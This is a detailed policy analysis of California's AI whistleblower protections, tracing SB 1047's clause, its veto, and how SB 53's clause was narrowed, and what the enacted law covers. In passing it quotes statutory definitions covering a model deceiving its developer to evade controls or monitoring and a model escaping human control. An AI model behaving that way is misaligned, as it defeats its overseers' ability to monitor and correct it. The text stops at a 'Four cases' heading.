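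In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI no longer insisted that states stay out of frontier safety, and wrote that California's leadership worked best when it "complements effective global and federal safety ecosystems". In 2026 it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Kokotajlo and Saunders were therefore right that OpenAI could accept state rules of this general kind, though this does not prove that its 2024 objections were insincere.

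### A right to tell the government only

In their letter's main passage on whistleblowing, the two wrote that if a developer does something seriously unsafe, its employees "will be the first to know", and that silencing them puts everyone at risk. They described the clause as protecting people who tell the attorney general that a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They did not mention reports to the labor commissioner or the protection for reporting breaches of the bill, and they emphasized dangers that break no law, as the "Right to Warn" letter had. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic who interviewed Saunders while the bill was pending, said in *Scoop* that he came away with the impression that the whistleblower protections were one of the most important reasons for passing it.

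The two also praised a limit on the clause. They wrote that the bill struck "a careful balance" with companies' intellectual property because developers could redact sensitive information from published documents and because it went no further than "only protecting disclosures to government officials". This protection was narrower than the one they had asked companies for in June. Praising the limit was sensible advocacy days before a final vote, since it answered the obvious objection that disgruntled staff would leak trade secrets to competitors or the press. But it was also a concession, because the bill would not have protected an employee who took a report elsewhere after the attorney general ignored it.

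OpenAI did not respond to any of the former employees' specific points. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial, and would keep talking to governments and civil society. The company had used the same phrase about debate after the June letter. Kwon had written to Wiener that OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", but he named only the bill's general focus on safety. Over the summer, OpenAI disputed whether California should supervise frontier models at all, but it gave lawmakers no argument against letting employees warn the state.

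Saunders and Kokotajlo held up Anthropic's way of arguing as the better example, because the company had asked for specific amendments and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial. They disliked some of the amendments it had requested. Anthropic's endorsement was cautious, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some aspects of the bill still seemed "concerning or ambiguous".

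### The September statement by AI company staff

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, a much larger group of around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked him to sign it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards, and called the bill "a meaningful step forward".

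Counts of the signatories vary slightly. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113 and quotes The San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill. Of these, 19 were at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. About a third of the signatories therefore openly contradicted their current employer. The figure may be higher, because others signed anonymously.

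Some of the other signatories, including Saunders and Kokotajlo, had already left the companies they were criticising. Others agreed with their employers, or at least did not clash with them. Chris Olah is a co-founder of Anthropic, which leaned in favour of the bill, and Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, supported it. Neither Axios nor Tech.co gives a full breakdown of current and former staff. The groups that sponsored the bill blurred the distinction further by counting "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" among its supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

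The 15 people at OpenAI are the most telling part of the list. Only four current OpenAI employees had signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June, all of them anonymously. By September many more were willing to disagree with the company in a public statement, but supporting a bill that has already passed both houses is safer than describing safety failures at work, and the signatories disclosed nothing confidential. The passages that Axios and Tech.co quote are about testing and safeguards, and Axios itself added that the bill would also protect whistleblowers. The statement is good evidence that a substantial minority of signatories publicly disagreed with their employers over regulation, but weaker evidence of what they thought about the whistleblower clause.

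### Saunders before the US Senate

Eight days later, on 17 September, Saunders testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee at a hearing on insiders' views of AI oversight. He was asking Congress to act, and OpenAI had said that Congress should act first. His prepared remarks do not mention SB 1047.

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told senators that if the government wanted to hear from people inside AI companies, it must make it "safe and easy" for them to come forward, with a clear point of contact and legal protection for employees who report problems. He wanted outsiders to test models before and after release and to share the results. He also supported an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency, as two members of the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had proposed. He did not say how broad the legal protection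 should be, but he attached the full "Right to Warn" letter, which made broader demands about experts and the public.

Saunders's testimony included more specific inside knowledge than anything in the August letter. He said that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, weaknesses in its security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect covered models against theft, so an engineer who found the same weakness around a model large enough for the bill to cover could have reported it to the attorney general as a suspected violation. Under California's general whistleblower law, the engineer would first have needed to identify some other law that the company's poor security had violated.

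Other parts of his testimony were informed opinion. He told the senators that OpenAI's newest system, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that he thought it plausible that someone could build artificial general intelligence within three years. OpenAI announced o1 days before the hearing and seven months after he left, so he was judging it as an outsider. His broader claim that the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" drew on his time there, but he gave the senators no dates or documents to check it against.

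### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, one day before his deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. The bill also ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he worried about holding back innovation in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

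OpenAI got the result it had asked for, but the governor did not adopt its central argument and came closer to its former employees on the state's role in regulating AI. He rejected the view that California has no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he accepted the need for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He did not repeat the prediction that developers would leave.

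Newsom's veto message does not mention the whistleblower clause, the employees' statement or the letter from Saunders and Kokotajlo. Only one of his stated reasons, that the bill overlooked the dangers of smaller models, applies to the clause. The clause bound only developers of covered models and their contractors, so it would not have protected staff at a company that built only small, specialised models. It partly addressed his concern, however, because staff at the companies it did bind could also have reported dangerous smaller models. His complaint about strict standards for basic functions concerned developers' duties rather than who may report a danger. A governor of California cannot sign part of a policy bill and veto the rest, so rejecting SB 1047 meant rejecting the whistleblower clause too.

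Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Newsom promised to work with the legislature and outside experts on a replacement, and convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to advise the state on what it should contain.

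## How SB 53's whistleblower clause was drafted and narrowed

After the veto, Wiener returned to the part of SB 1047 that companies had argued against least. In early 2025 he introduced SB 53 as a placeholder that only declared an intent to legislate on advanced AI. He then added whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, describes a bill with little else in it. The committee had received no opposition in time for the hearing. The Senate later passed the bill 37 to 0.

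### The clause in spring 2025

The April clause applied to developers that had trained a general-purpose AI model with at least $100 million worth of computing power. Such a developer could not silence or punish an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a "critical risk", or that the developer had made false or misleading statements about managing one. A critical risk was a foreseeable and material risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, a model acting criminally with little human involvement, or a model escaping control.

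In one respect, SB 53's clause was better than SB 1047's, which had protected only reports to two state officials. SB 53 also protected reports to federal authorities and to colleagues with authority to investigate.

The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. In a letter that the Senate committee's staff quoted, the sponsors and their allies argued that AI researchers "will likely be the first to know" about a dangerous product, but that broad confidentiality agreements could stop them from telling even the government. They also repeated the 2024 argument that existing law did not protect reports of dangers that broke no law. They added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, so requiring one would only make an emerging norm compulsory.

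The Senate broadened the clause before the bill reached the Assembly in late May. The April text banned any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented a report, but the Institute for Law & AI doubted that this phrase would cover an individual non-disclosure agreement. The next version added the word "contract" and let employees report to their own managers. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page where the California news outlet collects the official digest of each version, shows both changes. The legislative tracker PolicyRisk's *SB 53* (2025) lists no Assembly amendments before 8 July, so the Senate must have made these changes.

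### The working group's report and the July amendments

Newsom's working group published its final report on 17 June 2025. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report noted that whistleblower laws tend to focus on illegal conduct, although a company can take a clear risk and break its own policies without breaking any law. It gave the example of a company releasing a model without following its own safety protocol, which closely resembles what Kokotajlo said had happened in India in 2022. The report said lawmakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of good-faith reports.

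The San Francisco Public Press reports that the group recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties because this would bring "stronger accountability benefits". The group did not endorse any particular bill.

On 8 July, Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the report. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the new text. Large developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol and a report on each new model, and tell the attorney general about serious incidents. The only misconduct the whistleblower clause had covered was false or misleading statements about risk. Now it covered any breach of these new transparency rules, along with activities that posed a "catastrophic risk", the new name for critical risk.

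The July text protected a wide group of people. It defined an employee as anyone "who performs services for an employer", which covered all ordinary staff. It expressly included corporate officers, as well as contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who helped to assess, manage or address catastrophic risk. Another provision barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that did this work, or those firms' staff. A specialist at an outside testing company could therefore have taken an alarming result to the attorney general, but the provision did not expressly stop the developer from dropping the testing company afterwards.

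The committee's amendments changed the definitions that the whistleblower clause relied on, but not the clause itself. They lowered the threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50 and limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. They also required independent audits from 2030.

### The amendments of 2 and 5 September

The amendments of 2 September removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, but did not narrow the whistleblower clause. The official digest for that version still refers to an "employee" and to activities that "pose a catastrophic risk". An Assembly floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), also describes protection for employees and contractors, but it is weaker evidence because it reuses passages about earlier versions.

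The narrowing came three days later. The Privacy Committee's two analyses, for its hearings in July and September, give the wording before and after:

| | July text | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey the clause | a "large developer" | a "frontier developer" |
| Who has protection | "a person who performs services for an employer" | "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
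| Which dangers they may report | activities that "pose a catastrophic risk" | a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk |
| How the harm must arise | from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | from a "single incident" |
| Which colleagues may receive a report | "another employee" with authority to investigate | "another covered employee" with that authority |

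The new term "covered employee" removed contractors, advisers and board members from the clause. In July, only those outsiders had needed a role in managing risk, but the September text applied the same kind of condition to the company's own employees. An engineer on an unrelated product who came across alarming test results would have had protection under the July text but might have had none under the September one. Corporate officers also lost their separate mention. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) notes that the clause no longer protected third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors".

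In the federal statute that Bullock and Arnold had cited to the working group, a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety is reportable by itself. SB 53 used the same phrase but also required the danger to result from a catastrophic risk, so adding the phrase could only reduce what staff could report.

The definition of catastrophic risk also became narrower. The July version covered a model that assisted in a cyberattack, but the new text required the model to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. It also excluded risks from information already public in a similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government.

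Employees could still report violations of the transparency rules, but fewer things counted as violations. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally, and a false statement was no longer a violation if the developer had made it reasonably and in good faith.

Under the clause, protected employees may report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press misread the clause in a harsher account, writing that staff could report only four types of critical safety incident, three of them involving an injury or death that had already happened. The list of incidents helps to determine which employees are protected.

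One change widened the clause to cover every frontier developer, meaning any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever its revenue. Only the duty to run an anonymous internal channel remained limited to large frontier developers.

### Who asked for the changes

The committee's staff wrote that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and listed the removal of contractors among the changes. The opponents' letters support this explanation better for some amendments than for others.

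In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had criticized the definition of catastrophic risk. They said it was contradictory to list a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct, and they wanted the bill to exclude publicly available data and cases where the model's contribution was not material. The September text made all of these changes. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had separately complained that the definition left too much to the judgment of whistleblowers and regulators.

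In July, the trade groups asked for a smaller change on contractors than they got. They wrote that the whistleblower clause needed protection against abuse that could harm a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. They also objected to calling contractors "employees", which might lead to disputes over whether such workers were legally employees for other purposes, and suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. The September text introduced a new term but left contractors out. The trade groups had said they were exploring other ways to limit abuse, so they may have asked for more in private.

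Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, gave the most direct account of what AI companies wanted. He told the San Francisco Public Press that they had pressed Wiener's team to consider the economic and public relations damage insiders could cause by revealing proprietary information. If too many people had protection, Gandhi said, the number who might use it unfairly "goes really high". He said the companies also worried about being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers". Encode was one of the bill's sponsors, and Gandhi had no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's influence over it. But in the published interview he does not name a company or say who proposed the new definition.

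Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, told the Privacy Committee on 11 September that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He did not say which side had wanted which change.

Wiener also mentioned the administration's involvement. He went through the main amendments for the committee but did not mention the removal of contractors or the new definition of a covered employee. He described the clause as protecting anyone working at an AI lab who sees something dangerous, which was broader than the text. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position on the bill, he said he could not speak for them.

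When the San Francisco Public Press asked about the late amendments just after the bill passed, Wiener said he could not recall the details. His spokesperson later declined to name the people and organisations involved, writing that "we are unable to answer these questions." The newspaper also requested legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee provided letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that permitted but did not require it to withhold them.

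Wiener's staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a technology trade group, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Anthropic then supported the bill, and its letter to the committee praised the "clear whistleblower protections" without discussing who should have them. This is not evidence that Anthropic asked for the narrowing. The available records show that industry pressed for a narrower clause and that the administration helped negotiate the final text, but they don't show who proposed limiting protection to covered employees.

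Legislators had little time to examine the change. The Assembly Judiciary Committee, which was responsible for the whistleblower provisions, had approved the bill on 1 July, two months before the narrowing. The Privacy Committee reheard the bill six days after the amendments and allowed two witnesses on each side. Its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. The full Assembly passed it 45 to 7 the next day, according to the California Legislature's final floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

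### Arguments for and against the narrowing

The trade groups still opposed the clause after the September amendments. They argued that California should not rewrite its whistleblower law for one industry, and that existing law's protection for reports of illegal conduct makes sense because illegality is a clear standard. In research, they wrote, experts may disagree about what counts as a risk, so "specific and substantial danger" is a subjective test.

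They had a point about uncertainty, because a company cannot easily plan around a standard that its own scientists would apply differently. But the uncertainty also hurts employees, who may not know whether they are protected until a court decides, and covering fewer people does not make the test clearer.

Their claim that existing law covered AI safety was weaker. They cited Labor Code section 6310, which protects reports of unsafe working conditions, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose whistleblower section mainly concerns fraud. Neither would clearly protect someone who reported that a model could assist a terrorist. The working group had identified the same gap in its June report.

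Gandhi's argument about trade secrets deserves more weight, because a false or careless report could seriously harm a company even if it stayed within government. But the bill already had safeguards against leaks, which would have applied equally to reports from contractors. Staff could report only to officials and certain people inside the company, and their reports to the state were exempt from California's public records law. Officials also had to consider trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government.

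The better case for narrowing the clause is political. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year before he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and employees gain more from a limited protection that becomes law than from a wide one that doesn't. Still, nobody involved has said publicly that he would have vetoed SB 53 for protecting contractors, and his own experts had reportedly recommended covering them.

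Some of the bill's early supporters regretted its narrower scope. Margaux Ewen directs the whistleblower protection programme at The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers from large technology companies. She told the San Francisco Public Press that the change threatened transparency in an industry that already had few rules. In her view, a broad definition protects potential whistleblowers and the people affected by the technology.

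Tracy Rosenberg, advocacy director of the privacy group Oakland Privacy, wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections, but she said the clause covered "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company". She also thought an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage. That overstates the burden, because the clause requires reasonable cause, not proof, but an employee must still judge whether a danger could reach a very high threshold.

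Whistleblower laws in other industries support the critics' argument for protecting contractors. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of hazards even when no law has been broken. The amendment also removed protection for outside safety testers, who were especially likely to discover a dangerous capability. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.

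### What former lab employees did for SB 53

Former lab employees had a much smaller documented role in SB 53 than in SB 1047. The clearest evidence of their involvement is that the Privacy Committee listed the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, among the bill's supporters in July and September 2025. The committee's staff did not quote any argument from the group, and its registration as a supporter is weak evidence of how much Kokotajlo himself did for the bill. The staff also cited *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, in a footnote on how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive, but they chose that source themselves, and the citation was not lobbying by Kokotajlo.

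No speaker in the transcript of the September hearing is identified as a former employee of a leading AI lab. Billen and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action testified for the bill, and representatives of the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network registered their support. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, but its lobbyist represented a company that the law would regulate.

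Former insiders might also have been expected to appear in *What They Are Saying* (2025), a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office published while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. It quotes eight supporters, mostly academics, entrepreneurs and nonprofit leaders, and presents none of them as a former employee of a leading AI lab. One, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. By comparison, Saunders and Kokotajlo had written to Newsom themselves that year, and around 120 current and former AI company employees had asked him to sign SB 1047.

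Former employees may have done more in private. The committee analyses quote only a few of the letters that legislators received, and the direct correspondence with Wiener's office remains withheld. No public record shows that any former employee worked on the bill through Encode, Economic Security California Action or the Secure AI Project.

Their arguments remained part of the campaign. In spring 2025 the sponsors wrote that researchers would likely be "the first to know", almost the same words Saunders and Kokotajlo had used in their August 2024 letter. But by then lawmakers had a more official source for the same point. The Privacy Committee's staff had opened their 2024 analysis of SB 1047 with the "Right to Warn" letter, but in 2025 they quoted the governor's working group to argue for protecting reports of dangers that broke no law.

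## Whom the enacted SB 53 protects, and for reporting what

The narrowed whistleblower clause took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California § 1107* (2025), a copy of the statute on the legal research site Counsel Stack. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added the clause to the Labor Code as three sections. Section 1107 defines the terms, section 1107.1 sets out the rights and remedies, and section 1107.2 is a single sentence about equity. An employee considering reporting a danger would need to know whether the law applies to the company, whether it covers their job and their concern, whom they can safely tell, and what a court could do if the company punished them.

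### Which companies the clause binds

The clause applies to every frontier developer as soon as it starts training a general-purpose model that will exceed 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold that defines them.

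SB 53 probably does not bind a company that only customises someone else's model. Neil Chilson, a technology policy commentator who thought the bill's costs outweighed its benefits, read the definition of a frontier developer that way in *More on SB 53*. One of his readers objected that the computing power counted towards the threshold seems to include the original training run. Chilson's reading fits the text better, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Labor Code governs only employment contracts under California law, so a researcher hired in London under English law would need protection from another law.

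It is harder to tell whether the threshold covers every leading company. In January 2026 the institute could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and its list did not include Anthropic, Google or Meta. In December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic seems to be counting roughly as SB 53 does.

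The law may still cover Anthropic's staff despite Kaplan's statement. A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and Kaplan's word "most" allows for exceptions. A reply to backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded the threshold. The definition has no expiry date, so a company that has trained one such model remains bound even if all its later models are smaller. Its staff can report dangers from those smaller models too, because the Labor Code defines catastrophic risk by reference to "foundation models", which are general-purpose models of any size.

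But the threshold would exclude a company that reached the frontier without crossing 10^26, and Kaplan's figures make such a company easier to imagine. Outsiders would struggle to identify it, since Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had usually been too high. An employee who wrongly assumed the law bound their employer would probably have no claim under it, because the "reasonable cause" standard applies to what the reported information shows, not to the employer's legal status. The best clue to that status is the notice that every frontier developer must give its covered employees, either by displaying it at work or by sending it in writing every year. Such a notice is good evidence that the company considers itself bound.

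The threshold may soon change. By 1 January 2027 the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until June 2026. The whistleblower clause uses the same definition of frontier developer, so if legislators changed it, the clause would change too. The review does not include the definition of a covered employee. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, a broader change that Newsom's administration proposed in November. Under such a law, staff at companies below the threshold would be protected when reporting more kinds of violations, because section 1102.5 protects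 reports of any breach of statute.

### Covered employees and everyone else

SB 53 creates two tiers of protection. Covered employees may report certain dangers even if nobody has broken a law. Other employees must rely on section 1102.5, which protects only reports of illegal conduct. Because of SB 53, that now includes breaches of its transparency rules.

| | Covered employees, under section 1107.1 | All employees, under section 1102.5 |
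|---|---|---|
| What they may report | a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | a breach of any statute or regulation, including SB 53 |
| Officials they may tell | the attorney general or a federal authority | any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry |
| Colleagues they may tell | a superior, or another covered employee able to investigate or correct the problem | a superior, or any employee able to investigate or correct the problem |
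| What the employer may not use to silence them | a rule, regulation, policy or contract | a rule, regulation or policy |

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Princeton University researcher Sophie Luskin (2025) questioned how the tiers fit together, finding it unclear what legislators meant by leaving other whistleblower law in place. But the statute is fairly explicit on this point, since section 1107.1 preserves the right of employees who are not covered to report violations of SB 53 under section 1102.5. Covered employees also keep their rights under section 1102.5.

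Whether an employee is covered depends on their responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, of which the Labor Code lists four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death, injury or property damage;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

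The Institute for Law & AI notes that almost anyone who works on information security helps to address the risk of stolen weights, so the definition could cover a substantial share of a company's staff. On the narrowest reading, it would cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks the wording probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide. The text somewhat supports the broader reading, because it refers to an employee's responsibilities rather than job titles, and the act instructs courts to interpret it liberally. Even so, an employee may have to decide whether to speak before a court has settled the matter.

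SB 53's definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees. Luskin would protect everyone who works in AI, including contractors and external auditors. She prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Grassley proposed in May 2025. It would cover former employees and independent contractors, and would require only that whistleblowers act in good faith.

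One of the clause's improvements is that a frontier developer may neither enter into nor enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from making a report under section 1107.1. The developer therefore cannot rely on an old confidentiality agreement to prevent such a report. Employees outside the covered group still depend on the weaker wording of section 1102.5.

### Dangers that have not yet caused harm

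To report a danger that breaks no law, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

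- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the late amendments, and the Institute for Law & AI disagree about whether the clause protects people who speak up before anyone is hurt. In the newspaper's article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that employees are protected only if a safety problem has already led to injury or death, or if they predict a rogue AI that could cause a catastrophe. A table in the article lists reports made before harm occurs as "Not protected". The institute reads the clause as encouraging employees to come forward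 before their concerns turn into concrete harms.

The institute is right about covered employees. Section 1107.1 does not require an injury, and a foreseeable risk is one that has not yet come about. Winshell's requirement of past harm comes from the list of critical safety incidents, which only helps define who is covered. The danger can also come from a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon, not just from a rogue AI. When the newspaper asked Senator Wiener in November 2025 whether the law protected reports made before harm, he replied, "I think it would be before or after," which was correct for covered employees.

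Winshell's conclusion is closer to the truth for people outside the covered group. An engineer in that position can never rely on SB 53 to report a danger that is lawful, and has to find a breach of law instead. Some breaches, such as a false public statement about safety, can happen long before anyone is hurt. But a company can fail to report an incident only after one has happened, and by then, as the institute points out, harm has usually occurred, though deception by a model is an exception.

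Even covered employees face a demanding test, because they must have reasonable cause to expect an unusually large amount of harm. A risk of 50 deaths is too small. The institute notes that New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to a single person. A model that might kill hundreds of people through unrelated accidents at different times may not qualify, because no single incident would be large enough. "Reasonable cause to believe" is itself the ordinary Californian standard, and the institute considers it friendly to whistleblowers, though Luskin argues that requiring more than a good-faith belief departs from standard whistleblower law.

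The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical would probably fall outside the definition. The damage would be far less than $1 billion, and the institute reads the definition as excluding any attack that a human directs. The employee's better argument would be that the company publicly misrepresented the test results, which SB 53 may have made illegal.

Winshell warns that the exclusion for lawful federal activity could leave employees unprotected if a federal agency accidentally killed people with an AI system it could not control. Winshell also notes that the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. An employee could argue that the danger came from the developer's flawed work, not from the agency's use of the system, but it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts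 with a federal contract.

### Who may receive a report

Covered employees may report to the officials and colleagues in the table or use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The clause does not protect them if they go to a journalist, an outside expert or the public, even when the danger is imminent.

Luskin was unsure whether "Attorney General" meant California's or the federal one. It must be California's, because the act requires the attorney general to send state legislators an annual summary of covered employees' reports. The federal attorney general would count as a federal authority anyway. A member of Congress might not, as both Luskin and the institute note. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, is not on the list of recipients for reports of dangers that break no law, but any employee may report illegal conduct to it under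 section 1102.5.

According to the institute, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene after a report if the company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established responsibility for such risks. The clause also does not promise the employee confidentiality. The attorney general's annual summaries, the first of which is due in 2027, must omit anything that would compromise confidentiality, but the attorney general may pass individual reports to the governor, legislators and other agencies.

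Large frontier developers must also run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. They need only believe in good faith that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. As in SB 1047, the company must send the employee monthly updates and brief its officers and directors every quarter, except any the employee has accused.

The institute points out that employees need only good faith to use the channel, but section 1107.1 forbids retaliation only against those who had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry may therefore have used the channel properly and still have no claim for retaliation if their name gets out. The institute expects that companies could often work out who made a report, especially if few employees may use the channel, and the law does not forbid them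 to try. The law also does not specify who runs the channel, and employees may hesitate to use one run by in-house lawyers, who owe their duties to the company.

### What a court can do about retaliation

An employee whose company retaliates can sue it. The employee must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Placing this burden on the company helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about why it dismissed someone.

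The employee can also ask for temporary or preliminary injunctive relief. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The court may make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

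Luskin points out that the clause does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, which other whistleblower laws commonly specify, and that it allows employers to require private arbitration. The institute assumes that a successful employee could recover damages. That seems likely, since section 1107.1 adds to the remedies under other state laws without replacing them, but the employee may have to litigate the point.

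SB 53 also left the civil penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, the amount section 1102.5 already set. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.002% of the year's revenue. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for publishing a false safety statement, a hundred times the penalty for retaliating against the employee who exposes it. As SB 1047 would have done, SB 53 leaves it doubtful whether the retaliation penalty applies when an employee has reported a danger that breaks no law.

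### Lost equity

Section 1107.2 of SB 53 does not specifically protect employees' shares, though employees might expect it to after OpenAI's exit agreements. Its only mention of equity provides that a loss in its value does not count as damage to or loss of property. The San Francisco Public Press took this to mean that whistleblowers could not sue over a fall in the share price after their disclosure.

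The whistleblower sections mention damage to or loss of property only in their definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Section 1107.2 therefore prevents someone from arguing that a model is a catastrophic risk because a scandal could cut a company's market value by $1 billion. Staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee likewise listed it among the exemptions from the bill's definitions of risk. The section does not stop a whistleblower from seeking compensation for shares that the company took away.

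No other part of the clause mentions equity, salary or benefits. A company that cancelled someone's vested shares because they had reported a danger to the attorney general would very probably be retaliating. But SB 53 does not forbid a company from making equity conditional on a promise never to criticise it publicly, as long as the promise allows protected reports. The law would not have prevented the choice Kokotajlo faced between his equity and his freedom to criticise OpenAI publicly.

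### Four cases

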